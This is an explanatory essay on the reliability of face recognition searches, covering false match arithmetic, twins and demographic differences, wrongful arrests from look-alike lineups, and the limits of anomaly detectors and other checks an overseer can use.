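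Investigators who search without a threshold look at a ranked list, which changes the calculation. If the right face always came first when the software found it, the top candidate would be right in 47.5 percent of searches at a base rate of 50 percent, and in about 1 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. False matches lower on the list would waste time, but they wouldn't make the top candidate less likely to be right.

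The simplest version of this arithmetic assumes that the comparisons are independent and all have the same chance of a false match. If so, when searches average 10 false matches, only about one in 22,000 would have none. In practice, false matches cluster. One blurred probe may match hundreds of strangers while a hundred clear ones match nobody, and a person with five photographs in the database may produce five false matches at once. Clustering doesn't change the average number of false matches, but it makes the average a poor predictor of the number in any single search.

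The average is right only if the software's tested false match rate applies to the photographs in question. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), shows that false match rates at a fixed threshold rise when images have very low resolution or the head is turned away from the camera. An operator who multiplies a rate measured on passport-style pictures by the size of a database will therefore underestimate the number of false matches from poor images. Tests on people who are not trying to pass as someone else will also understate how often deliberate impostors succeed.

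### What the best systems achieve

NIST tests search software that companies submit voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in the 2025 results, the best system searched 1.6 million mugshots and missed 0.05 percent of the people who were in the database. Its threshold was set so that 0.3 percent of searches for people who were not in the database still returned somebody. The error rate on this kind of task had fallen to a fifth of its 2020 level.

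If the false matches were spread evenly over the database, this would be a false match rate of about one in 530 million comparisons. At this level of accuracy, about 99.7 percent of matches would be right if half the people sought were in the database, and 77 percent if one in 100 were. If a shop or police force scanned everyone who walked past a camera and only one in 1,000 was on its list, about three in four alerts would be wrong, even if the system were as accurate on passers-by as on mugshots.

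The test also shows why accuracy on one database doesn't carry over to a larger one. At the same threshold, a database of 12 million mugshots should produce false matches in about 2.2 percent of searches rather than 0.3 percent. Clearview, a company whose software many US police agencies use, claims to have more than 70 billion face images from the internet. At one false match in 530 million comparisons, a search of all of them would return about 130 false matches. Many of those images must show the same people, so the matches would involve fewer than 130 innocent people. But internet photographs are also more varied than mugshots, which could make false matches more common. An operator who wants to limit false matches has to raise the threshold as the database grows and accept more misses.

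Current software is nevertheless very good at finding people. Grother added his own portrait from 2004 to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches using several very difficult photographs of him, including one in full profile and one with his face in shadow, ranked the old portrait first with a high score. Other photographs worked less well. For one, only one algorithm found the portrait, ranking it fifteenth.

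NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, face recognition software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. The share is probably lower with newer software. Companies still compete on the test, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest round. But Grother's slides show that even in the search of 12 million mugshots, some different-person scores were as high as those of true matches.

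Some of these are correct matches that the test counts as false because a police force recorded the same person under two names. The others Grother lists come from twins and siblings.

### Twins, relatives and demographic groups

According to Grother, about 0.7 percent of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4 percent are fraternal twins, and both kinds of twin birth have become more common since 1980. In a representative database of 10 million Americans, about 70,000 people would have an identical twin. If one twin commits a crime and only the other is in the database, a search may return the innocent twin with a score that would normally indicate a true match, so a stricter threshold offers little protection. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for its phones' face recognition, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike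 and children under 13.

Geradts tried to measure the problem with computer-generated faces, making "twins" by running the image generator twice on the same description. The recognizers matched 47 to 66 percent of these pairs in passport-style photographs. When the scores were converted to likelihood ratios, 73 to 82 percent of the pairs counted as evidence that both pictures showed the same person. For pairs of look-alikes, the share was 74 to 84 percent, and 7 to 9 percent received a ratio above 100. Since image generators tend to make faces too similar, real look-alikes may cause less trouble, but a high score could rule them out only if they were very different from the generated ones.

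False match rates also vary widely between groups. In an example from Grother, one algorithm compared pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, all at the same threshold. Two men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was about one in a million or less. False matches therefore occur mostly within a group, and the number a search produces depends on who is in the database and how many people it holds.

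Because of this difference, the same threshold can give trustworthy matches for one group and untrustworthy matches for another. Suppose a database contains equal numbers of Polish and Ghanaian men, and a police search for a Polish man returns an average of 0.1 false matches. If the ratio of about 15 also holds at that threshold, a search for a Ghanaian man returns an average of 1.5. If the man is in the database in half of searches, and the system has a 95 percent chance of finding him when he is, a match would be right 83 percent of the time in searches for Polish men and 24 percent of the time in searches for Ghanaian men. An operator who knows only the overall false match rate can't tell that matches are less reliable for Ghanaian men.

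The Federation of American Scientists summarizes NIST's results for many algorithms, again from comparisons of two photographs. Among the ten most accurate systems, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. For the best system of March 2025, the largest gap was between West African women over 65, who were falsely matched in about one in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, who were falsely matched in about one in 15,000.

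Part of that last gap may come from the data. Narrow groups contain fewer people, so their rates are less certain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another makes the ratio even less certain. Cameras differ between countries, and the number of photographs filed under the wrong name may too. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. NIST's results deserve more weight than a company's private estimate because NIST uses more than a billion comparisons and image collections that developers cannot see. Nobody has measured the differences equally well on surveillance images.

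### Suspects whom police find by resemblance

It matters which innocent people a search returns, as well as how many. When a search for the closest faces among millions is wrong, it returns someone who looks unusually like the culprit, because the software selects faces for resemblance.

A simple model shows how unusual such a person is. Suppose 100,000 people in a database fit a witness's description, and their similarity to the culprit's photograph follows a bell curve. The closest of them will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above average. The software and the witness will judge resemblance differently, but suppose their judgements have a correlation of 0.5. The innocent person would then match the witness's memory about 2.2 standard deviations better than an ordinary filler. For the culprits in Ayala, Smith and Wells's simultaneous lineups, the difference was only about 2.0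 standard deviations. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but under this model even a moderate correlation would make the innocent person as convincing as the culprit.

Police were finding suspects who merely looked like the culprit long before they had face search. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit and was exonerated in 2015. According to Wixted and Wells, he became a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch the victim had helped make. Her identification and testimony were the only evidence at trial linking him to the attack. The real attacker was a serial rapist who looked strikingly like him.

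Wixted and Wells argue that this was not bad luck, as they found no DNA exoneration that seems to result from chance resemblance alone. But if police look for someone who resembles a good sketch or a surveillance image, the person they find will resemble the culprit whether guilty or not. Ronald Cotton also became a suspect after somebody thought he looked like a composite picture. People who see a sketch on a wall can only name someone they know, whereas face search compares an image with millions of faces, so it should find closer look-alikes.

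Several experiments show how accurate confident witnesses are when an innocent suspect stands out. The table gives Wixted and Wells's calculations of suspect-identification accuracy at the highest level of confidence.

| Experiment | Why the innocent suspect stood out | Fair lineups | Unfair lineups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetmore and colleagues | He resembled the culprit moderately, and the fillers did so less | 100% | 80% |
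| Colloff, Wade and Strange | Only he had the culprit's distinctive feature, such as a black eye | about 86% | about 66% |
| Mickes, Flowe and Wixted | His picture was a slightly altered photograph of the culprit | no comparison | about 70% |

Few of Wetmore's witnesses used the highest rating, so the 100 percent figure is less certain than it looks. At the next rating down, accuracy was 96 percent in fair lineups and 75 percent in unfair ones, a similar gap. When the suspect stood out, confident witnesses in all three experiments were wrong about him between a fifth and a third of the time.

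The experiment by Mickes, Flowe and Wixted most closely resembles a face search. The researchers slightly changed the culprit's hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape to create what was in effect a near twin for the target-absent lineups. In simultaneous lineups, witnesses identified the culprit 50 percent of the time and the near twin 26 percent of the time. Showing the faces one at a time did not help, since confident witnesses were again right only about 70 percent of the time.

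The unfair lineups in Wetmore's and Colloff's studies had poor fillers, and better ones would have solved the problem. But a suspect who looks almost exactly like the culprit stands out even when the fillers fit the witness's description perfectly. The usual mock-witness check would miss this.

None of these experiments used suspects from a real face search, so they don't give an accuracy figure for such lineups. A typical search result may be less similar to the culprit than an edited photograph of him. But even Wixted and Mickes, the researchers who place the most trust in confident witnesses, write that an identification is unlikely to be reliable if the suspect is in the lineup because he resembles a publicized photograph, however well the police run the procedure. Their 97 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to suspects from a face search.

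### Why a later lineup is not independent confirmation

Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. All three were innocent. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes the same sequence in each case. Face recognition software returned the wrong person, police put that person's photograph in a lineup with five fillers, and a witness picked it. Police then obtained an arrest warrant based only on the search result and the identification.

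Detroit's policy at the time of the last two arrests already required officers to treat a search result as only a lead and to investigate further. They did so by showing a witness the lineup. Two of the suspects differed visibly from the person the police wanted. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, as Yu and Wessler note in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Woodruff was eight months pregnant, while the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

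The same resemblance can cause errors in both the search and the lineup, although the lineup seemed to confirm the search because it relied on a human memory instead of an image. An innocent person who looks enough like the culprit to come top in a search of millions is also likely to look familiar to someone who saw the culprit. Detroit's police chief acknowledged this after Woodruff's case, saying that going straight from a search to a lineup can taint the lineup "by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect".

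Overlooking this can make a detective far too confident. Suppose a search result has a 35 percent chance of being right, the same as the estimated base rate in Houston. In an ordinary fair lineup, a very confident identification is about 33 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent, so a detective who treats the lineup as independent evidence will conclude that the chance of guilt is 95 percent. But if an innocent suspect would be a near twin of the culprit, the ratio is only about 2.3, and the correct chance is 56 percent.

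A witness's failure to pick the suspect is also weaker evidence of innocence than usual. With the near twin, witnesses did not pick the suspect in 50 percent of lineups that contained the culprit and 74 percent of those that did not. An even chance of guilt beforehand would therefore fall only to about 40 percent.

The Detroit cases and the other known wrongful arrests don't show how often such lineups fail, because a lineup seldom attracts attention when the witness rejects a search result or correctly confirms one.

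As a remedy, Wixted and Wells propose choosing the fillers in the same way as the suspect. If police found the suspect through a sketch or surveillance image, the fillers should resemble that image as well as fit the witness's description. An innocent suspect then no longer stands out, and most mistaken witnesses will pick a filler. This would be a clear improvement on the Detroit lineups, but it has practical difficulties.

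Police would need fillers who resemble the image as closely as the suspect does. They could use the next five faces on the candidate list, but one of those might be the culprit. Fillers from a smaller collection of people they know to be innocent would be less similar. In the bell-curve model, the closest of 1,000 faces is about 3.2 standard deviations above average in similarity, compared with 4.4 for the closest of 100,000, so the suspect would still stand out.

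Very similar fillers also make the culprit harder to identify. Suppose police could find five fillers who were all as close to the culprit as the near twin in Mickes, Flowe and Wixted's experiment, where discriminability (d′) was only 0.63. A witness who always picked the best match would pick a guilty suspect about 33 percent of the time and an innocent one about 17 percent of the time. The innocent suspect would be safer than the near twin, whose risk was 26 percent. But an identification would still be only about twice as likely if the suspect were guilty, which is hardly better than before. Using such similar fillers therefore protects innocent suspects, but the witness's choice is still not strong evidence, because the witness must tell near-identical faces apart.

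A detective who compares the two photographs by eye adds even less, since the software has already compared the same images. Military base security in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams in 2021 on warrants from Maryland, and she spent six months in jail. The detectives in her case had relied on a face search result and their own impression that she looked like the woman in the bank's footage.

Some authorities no longer treat the search and the lineup as separate evidence. Under the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law.

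## Whether anomaly detectors can warn of a false match

An *anomaly detector* flags inputs unlike a system's training data. Current detectors catch many unfamiliar pictures and many bad photographs, so they could warn the overseer of some confident false matches before anybody acts on them. But an innocent person who looks like the culprit can produce a high score from two ordinary photographs, which contain nothing unfamiliar for a detector to flag.

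### Unfamiliar picture, missing answer, wrong answer

A warning might mean that the picture is unlike the training data, that the right answer is missing from the options, or that the system's answer is wrong. Engineers often use one score for all three. The table gives examples from a system that recognizes a company's employees, including Anna and her sister Beth. In each row, a different one of the three is marked "yes".

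| What happens | Is the picture unlike the training data? | Is the right person missing from the list? | Is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system correctly names Anna from a cartoon of her | Yes | No | No |
| A visitor's clear photograph gets the answer "none of these" | No | Yes | No |
| Anna's clear photograph gets the answer "Beth" | No | No | Yes |

In practice the three often occur together. For example, a classifier that must name somebody will always be wrong about a visitor. But a detector that works well on cartoons and visitors may be useless for Anna and Beth.

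Developers build face recognizers to compare people who were not in the training data, so an anomaly detector that flagged every new person would flag nearly everyone in a police search. A useful detector has to look for unfamiliar kinds of picture instead, such as a heavily blurred face or a photograph of a wall.

### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed flagging a picture when its highest softmax percentage is low. In separate tests on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this method had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating right answers from wrong ones and 0.96 for separating familiar pictures from foreign ones.

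The percentages were misleading, however. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 91 percent confidence on random noise and 86 percent on digits it misread. The method still worked because the network's confidence was usually even higher when it was right.

An *energy score* uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. With the sign arranged so that higher means more familiar, it is

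S = ln(Σ e^(zᵢ)).

When Anna scores 5 and five other people score 0, S is 5.03. If every score falls by 4, Anna's softmax percentage stays the same but S drops to 1.03, which could trigger a warning. But S may not fall when a picture is unfamiliar, because softmax training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

Distance methods ignore the final scores and look at the network's internal features. The most common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

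D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the picture's feature vector, μ the average vector for a class and Σ a matrix that records how much the features normally vary. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and a picture differs from the class average by 2 on each. Then D² is 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17, and nearly all of it comes from the feature that usually varies little. The detector calculates D² for every class and flags the picture if even the smallest value is large.

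A density model learns how probable a whole picture is, without using labels, so a detector can flag pictures with a low probability.

An ensemble can serve as a detector if engineers check whether its networks disagree. Suppose one network gives Anna 95 percent and another gives Ben 95 percent. Their average is an even split, the same as for two networks that each give both people 50 percent, but only the first pair disagrees. The usual measure of disagreement is the uncertainty of the networks' combined answer minus their average uncertainty. It is 0.71 bits for the first pair and 0 for the second.

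### High confidence in meaningless pictures

Researchers started to worry about unfamiliar inputs partly because of *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of pictures and keeps the changes that raise a classifier's confidence. Within 50 rounds it produced pictures that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence, although people could not see any digits in them.

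A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered pixels one by one, the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.6 percent, though pictures for 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 99 percent. When the algorithm built pictures from regular patterns, the median was 88 percent after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. These pictures often contained a feature typical of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, without showing the object itself.

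Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit classifier to put such pictures in a category of their own. The classifier learned to reject the old pictures, but the algorithm kept finding new ones that it misclassified, even after many rounds of retraining. The researchers searched deliberately for these failures, so the results don't show how often ordinary use would produce them. But a face search also selects the highest scores from millions of comparisons, so even rare errors can reach the top of a candidate list.

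Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for one common type of network some overconfidence is unavoidable. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of all inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.
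2. If someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region the gap between the highest score and the others almost always grows in proportion to α, so softmax confidence approaches 100 percent.

With two labels and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 73 percent at α = 1 and 99.995 percent at α = 10. Temperature scaling only slows this rise in confidence, since the gap still grows when divided by a constant.

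The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot be infinitely far from the training data. So Hein and colleagues also brightened images of random noise until the classifiers were 99.9 percent confident, then cut every pixel back to the allowed range. Each of the four classifiers was still over 95 percent confident on more than 98 percent of the resulting images.

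Training the networks to be unsure about noise largely fixed their overconfidence on it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 to 10 percent, which is chance for ten labels. But the training did not carry over to real photographs from unfamiliar categories, where average confidence stayed at 76.4 percent. In face matching, ordinary pictures of the wrong thing are a greater danger than noise.

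Density models, which seemed a more principled solution, can rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than the kind they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) took a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed on average 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the model rated the house numbers as far more likely. Two other types of density model did the same.

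Part of the explanation is that the house-number pictures vary less, which can give them a high density under a model trained on more varied pictures. A more general problem is that a density model has no information about what foreign inputs look like. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives 1 and −1 the same density, but a value of 1 is about 55 times as strong a sign of a foreign source as −1.

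### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test detectors on standard image collections, most often with a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Genç (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, calls anomalies *near* if they resemble the familiar categories and *far* if they differ more. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), the near collections include 49,000 photographs from 980 other categories of a larger version of ImageNet. The far collections include photographs of wild species and close-ups of textures.

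Besides AUROC, researchers report the share of foreign pictures that a detector misses when it accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) reported results for several detectors on one classifier. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.85 for near anomalies and 0.92 for far ones, and it missed 53 percent of the near and 37 percent of the far.

A warning from this detector is useful evidence, but the lack of one means little. It flags 47 percent of near anomalies and 5 percent of familiar pictures, so a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is a near anomaly rather than a familiar one by about 9.5. The absence of a flag lowers those odds only by a factor of about 1.8. If one picture in 100 is a near anomaly, about 9 percent of flagged pictures and 0.6 percent of unflagged pictures will be anomalies.

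No detector is best for every network. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC for near anomalies of 0.76 for the energy score and 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the opposite order for its network, with 0.62 for the energy score and 0.79 for Mahalanobis distance. An overseer therefore can't assume that a detector that worked on an old recognizer will work on a new one.

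Anomaly detectors don't always do better on stranger inputs either. The energy score in *Don't Replace, Complement* had an AUROC of 0.65 for near anomalies and 0.53, barely above chance, for far ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns that some detectors can miss extremely foreign inputs, which researchers often assume are the easiest to detect.

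The tests also have faults. A detector may succeed by recognizing which collection a photograph came from, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated result to this problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes tests in which researchers treated a category as foreign although the network had trained on it. It calls near anomalies the hardest kind to detect and the most important for safety.

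*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a test built from pictures in ImageNet's own validation set, so a detector is less able to exploit differences between collections. Across 21 detectors and several networks, the lowest miss rate on this test was 64.4 percent. The network that did best on other collections missed 21.2 percent of the foreign pictures in those collections and 65.0 percent in this test. But cleaning up 11 other test collections lowered the average miss rate from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, so faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are.

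### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve the problem. In their view, distance methods measure whether a picture's features are unusual and confidence methods measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, but neither measures whether the picture comes from a different source than the training data.

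Researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had learned only the features it needed for its three labels, so dogs produced almost the same features as cats, even though the two animals are easy to tell apart. As a detector of the unfamiliar dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

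A network's confidence can be low for familiar pictures and high for foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which lowers a network's confidence in the label even though the picture is completely familiar. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, they also missed over 60 percent of foreign pictures on average, because the networks labeled them too confidently.

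Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and foreign pictures to find out how much information the features contain. This classifier's AUROC on near anomalies was more than 5 points below perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. Real detectors, which can't be trained on the foreign pictures, did even worse because they had no way to select the features that would matter. The features that best revealed one foreign collection could make a detector worse at finding another.

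Several popular remedies have similar limits:

- Ensembles and related methods flag pictures on which plausible networks disagree. With enough training data the networks all agree, including about foreign pictures.
- Training a network to be unsure about examples of foreign pictures improved detection on most of the tests. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than 10 percent.
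- An extra "unseen" label, like a "none of these" output, depends on its training examples. When Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as unseen examples, it rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

"Wrong question" fairly describes what these scores measure, but an indirect sign can still be informative, as an AUROC of 0.92 for far anomalies shows. Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data generally improves detection. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar things that closely resemble familiar ones, where benchmark results are also worst.

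### Detecting actual mistakes

Even a perfect detector of foreign pictures might not help an overseer find wrong answers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers, partly to find out whether detectors succeed only because they flag pictures the classifier gets wrong. The detectors could generally tell foreign pictures from familiar ones the classifier had mislabelled, so they were detecting more than difficulty.

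Some classifiers had been trained on blends of two photographs, a common way to improve accuracy. For these, the detectors separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones about equally well whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar ones correctly. But they separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. A warning score can therefore help detect unfamiliar pictures while being practically useless for detecting mistakes.

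The conflict may be common. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods designed to find foreign inputs were generally worse at finding errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate the two abilities separately, although a system in use receives both familiar and foreign inputs. It argues for testing both abilities at once, which is closer to the problem of an overseer deciding whether to act, because the danger to the overseer is a wrong answer, whether the picture is ordinary or strange.

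### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any detector can be guaranteed to work. The paper extends their 2022 results. They assume that a detector is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mixture of familiar and foreign ones in unknown proportions. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate for every combination of familiar and foreign sources under consideration.

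No algorithm can do this for every combination of familiar and foreign sources, because the two may overlap. Suppose 10 percent of familiar pictures and 30 percent of foreign ones are clear frontal portraits, and nobody could tell which of these portraits are foreign. Accepting them is better than rejecting them only if fewer than a quarter of all pictures are foreign. The training data contain only familiar pictures, so the algorithm can't learn from them which rule to use.

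Even completely separate sources don't guarantee that detection can be learned. A finite training set always leaves gaps, and a new picture that falls in one could come from either the familiar source or a foreign one. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable in this case when the possible inputs are unlimited and the detector must choose from a limited set of rules, as an ordinary neural network of fixed size does.

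Detection is learnable for separate sources if the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough to represent nearly any rule. Digital images are technically finite in number, but the number of possible 112-by-112-pixel colour images has about 90,000 digits. A more practical case is one with only a few possible familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule is nearly the best both at accepting that source and at rejecting every foreign source that might accompany it.

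The theorems rule out a universal detector, but they don't show that detection fails in any particular application. Fang and colleagues recommend designing different detectors for different situations. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found more cases where detection can succeed, although they also strengthened the negative result for separate sources.

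In the clearest of these cases, every foreign picture lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts a foreign picture, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

Look-alikes violate this condition. If the familiar source consists of photographs of the people in a database, a stranger's photograph may be closer to Anna's photographs than some other pictures of Anna are, so no value of τ is safe, whatever method measures the distance.

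### Blurred probes and clear look-alikes

For faces, the most useful anomaly detector is an estimate of image quality. *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) found that rejecting the photographs people had rated worst reduced missed matches for all three recognizers it tested. It left false matches out of the evaluation because poor photographs may also give low match scores to pairs of different people.

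In that case, rejecting poor photographs would make the false match rate look worse. Suppose a million comparisons of different people include ten false matches, all between clear photographs. If a filter removes half of the comparisons because at least one photograph is poor, the same ten false matches remain among 500,000 comparisons, and the rate doubles. But two badly blurred photographs of different people can match each other strongly, and a filter that rejects them also removes false matches.

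A false match between look-alikes is an error in the pairing, so a filter that checks each photograph separately can't flag it without also flagging correct matches. Suppose Anna and Beth look alike, and each has two equally clear photographs. The system correctly matches Anna's photographs to each other and Beth's to each other, but it also matches one of Anna's to one of Beth's. If the filter flags the false match because it rates Anna's photograph as suspicious, it will also flag the correct match between Anna's two photographs. If it rates Beth's as suspicious instead, it will flag the correct match between hers.

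None of these studies ran a direct test, which would collect confident false matches between clear photographs and count how many a detector flags. But the indirect evidence supports the argument. In Grother's mugshot searches, twins and siblings produced some of the highest false scores. The dogs mistaken for cats show the same failure in an object classifier.

Witnesses have a similar blind spot, since a clear view doesn't warn them that the man in the lineup is the culprit's near twin.

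Researchers have also tried to identify people prone to false matches, including "lambs", the biometrics term for people who resemble many others. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) tested whether the scores from comparing a person's face with other people's faces could reveal lambs. It compared a synthetic average face with photographs of 250 people while varying pose, blur and noise, so any change in the scores must have come from image quality.

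*Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) concluded that such scores depend on both the person and the image. For 198 people photographed in two sessions, one recognizer's scores for how distinctive each face was correlated at 0.68 between sessions when all the photographs were frontal, but as low as 0.07 when the second photograph was taken from another angle. The recognizers are old, but the frontal result suggests that a warning about commonly confused faces is possible in good conditions. It would still miss a person who has an unusual face but also has an identical twin.

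### One filter among several

The best evidence for filtering comes from long-range surveillance video, where a system can choose among many frames of the same person. Tu and colleagues estimated how recognizable each frame was, then discarded some frames and gave less weight to others. At a false match rate of one in a million, this raised the share of true matches that a publicly available recognizer accepted from 8.5 to 59.8 percent, which made an accepted match about seven times stronger as evidence. A recognizer trained on similar video improved less, from 75 to 88.9 percent.

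Their test of body recognition on security cameras shows the filter's limits. Of the frames the filter kept, 60 percent were closer to the right person than to anyone else, compared with 19 percent of those it rejected. The filter helped, but 40 percent of the frames it kept were still closer to a wrong person. It also discarded every frame of some recordings, so the share of true matches the system could score fell from 80 to 72 percent.

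How much a filter helps an overseer depends on where the false matches come from. Suppose 1,000 high-scoring matches include 100 false ones, 60 from poor images and 40 from clear images of look-alikes. A quality filter that removes 80 percent of the poor-image errors, none of the look-alike errors and 10 percent of the true matches leaves 810 true matches and 52 false ones. Accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent. A filter that caught all the poor-image errors while removing the same number of true matches would raise accuracy only to 95 percent, because the 40 look-alike errors would remain.

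The errors that remain are also harder to spot. Look-alikes caused 40 percent of the false matches before filtering and 77 percent afterwards. A detective who sees a high score, two clear photographs and no warning will probably trust the match more, and on average is right to. But if the match is false, the person it identifies is probably a close look-alike, whom a witness may misidentify too.

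## What an overseer can check besides the score

Neither a high score nor a quality check can rule out a look-alike. An overseer who wants more evidence can check how highly the same software scores people who are not in the database, ask a person to compare the faces, or look for facts about the case that don't involve faces. But people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, and police have sometimes ignored facts that contradicted a match.

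### Searching for people who are not there

A face search has no fillers to expose mistakes, but an operator can get similar information by searching for people who are not in the database. Every match is then wrong, so the highest score shows how convincing a wrong match can look.

Dai and colleagues searched a training collection of about 2 million people for 4,000 whose own entries they had hidden. With an ArcFace network, the best score was above 0.396 in half the searches, above 0.451 in 5 percent and above 0.521 in 0.1 percent. The highest score in any search was 0.540.

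Another network, ViT-L, gave lower scores in the same test. Half of its best scores were above 0.305, and only 5 percent were above 0.359. A score of 0.40 would therefore be unusual from ViT-L but not from the ArcFace network, where nearly half of the absent people reached it. ViT-L had trained on these same people, which probably explains part of the difference.

A police force could use the same procedure to judge the score in a particular case:

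1. Collect photographs of several thousand people who are not in the database, or hide their entries.
2. Blur, shrink or darken the photographs until they are about as poor as the one in the case.
3. Search the real database for each person with the same software, and record the best score.
4. Count how many of these people reach the score in the case.
5. Repeat the test with people who are in the database, and count how many get a correct match with at least that score.

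Suppose 60 percent of searches for people in the database return the right person with at least this score, and 2 percent of searches for people not in it return someone with at least this score. The ratio of the two rates is 30. If there was an even chance beforehand that the database contained the culprit, a match with such a score is 97 percent likely to be right. If the chance was 10 percent, the match is 77 percent likely to be right. Each search covers the whole database, so the ratio already accounts for the database's size, which an ordinary false match rate does not.

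Dai and colleagues' results show why the photographs have to resemble the one in the case. Their limit of 0.521 should have flagged only about one absent person in 1,000, but it flagged 510 of the 3,567 people in the test collection IJB-C. About a third of those flags, roughly 176, were matches to training pictures with no discernible face, such as blank crops or severe blur. Nearly 5 percent of the people tested were therefore flagged by matches that were hardly genuine recognitions.

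Dai and colleagues used up to eight photographs of each IJB-C subject but only one picture in each hidden-entry search. Eight chances for a mistaken flag would raise the rate to 0.8 percent at most. Most of the excess probably comes from poor photographs in IJB-C, since recognizers tend to place all unrecognizable faces close together.

The procedure also gives little information about very rare errors, because only four of the 4,000 searches produced a score above the 0.1 percent limit. Few of the people in such a test will have a twin in the database, so the results describe a typical person who is missing from the database, not one whose twin is in it.

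An operator could instead add *decoys* to the database, real photographs of people who could not have committed the crimes under investigation. If the database holds N real entries and M decoys, and D searches return a decoy as the top match, then

false matches to real entries ≈ D × N / M.

The error estimate for the Houston lineups came from this reasoning. Suppose a police force adds 1 million decoys to 4 million real entries, and a year of searches gives 480 top matches to real people and 15 to decoys. If real entries cause false matches at the same rate as decoys, about 60 of the 480 are false, so 87.5 percent are right. The estimate is too favourable if the decoys are less likely to cause false matches, for example because they come from another country or have better photographs. Finding a million suitable decoys may be the hardest part.

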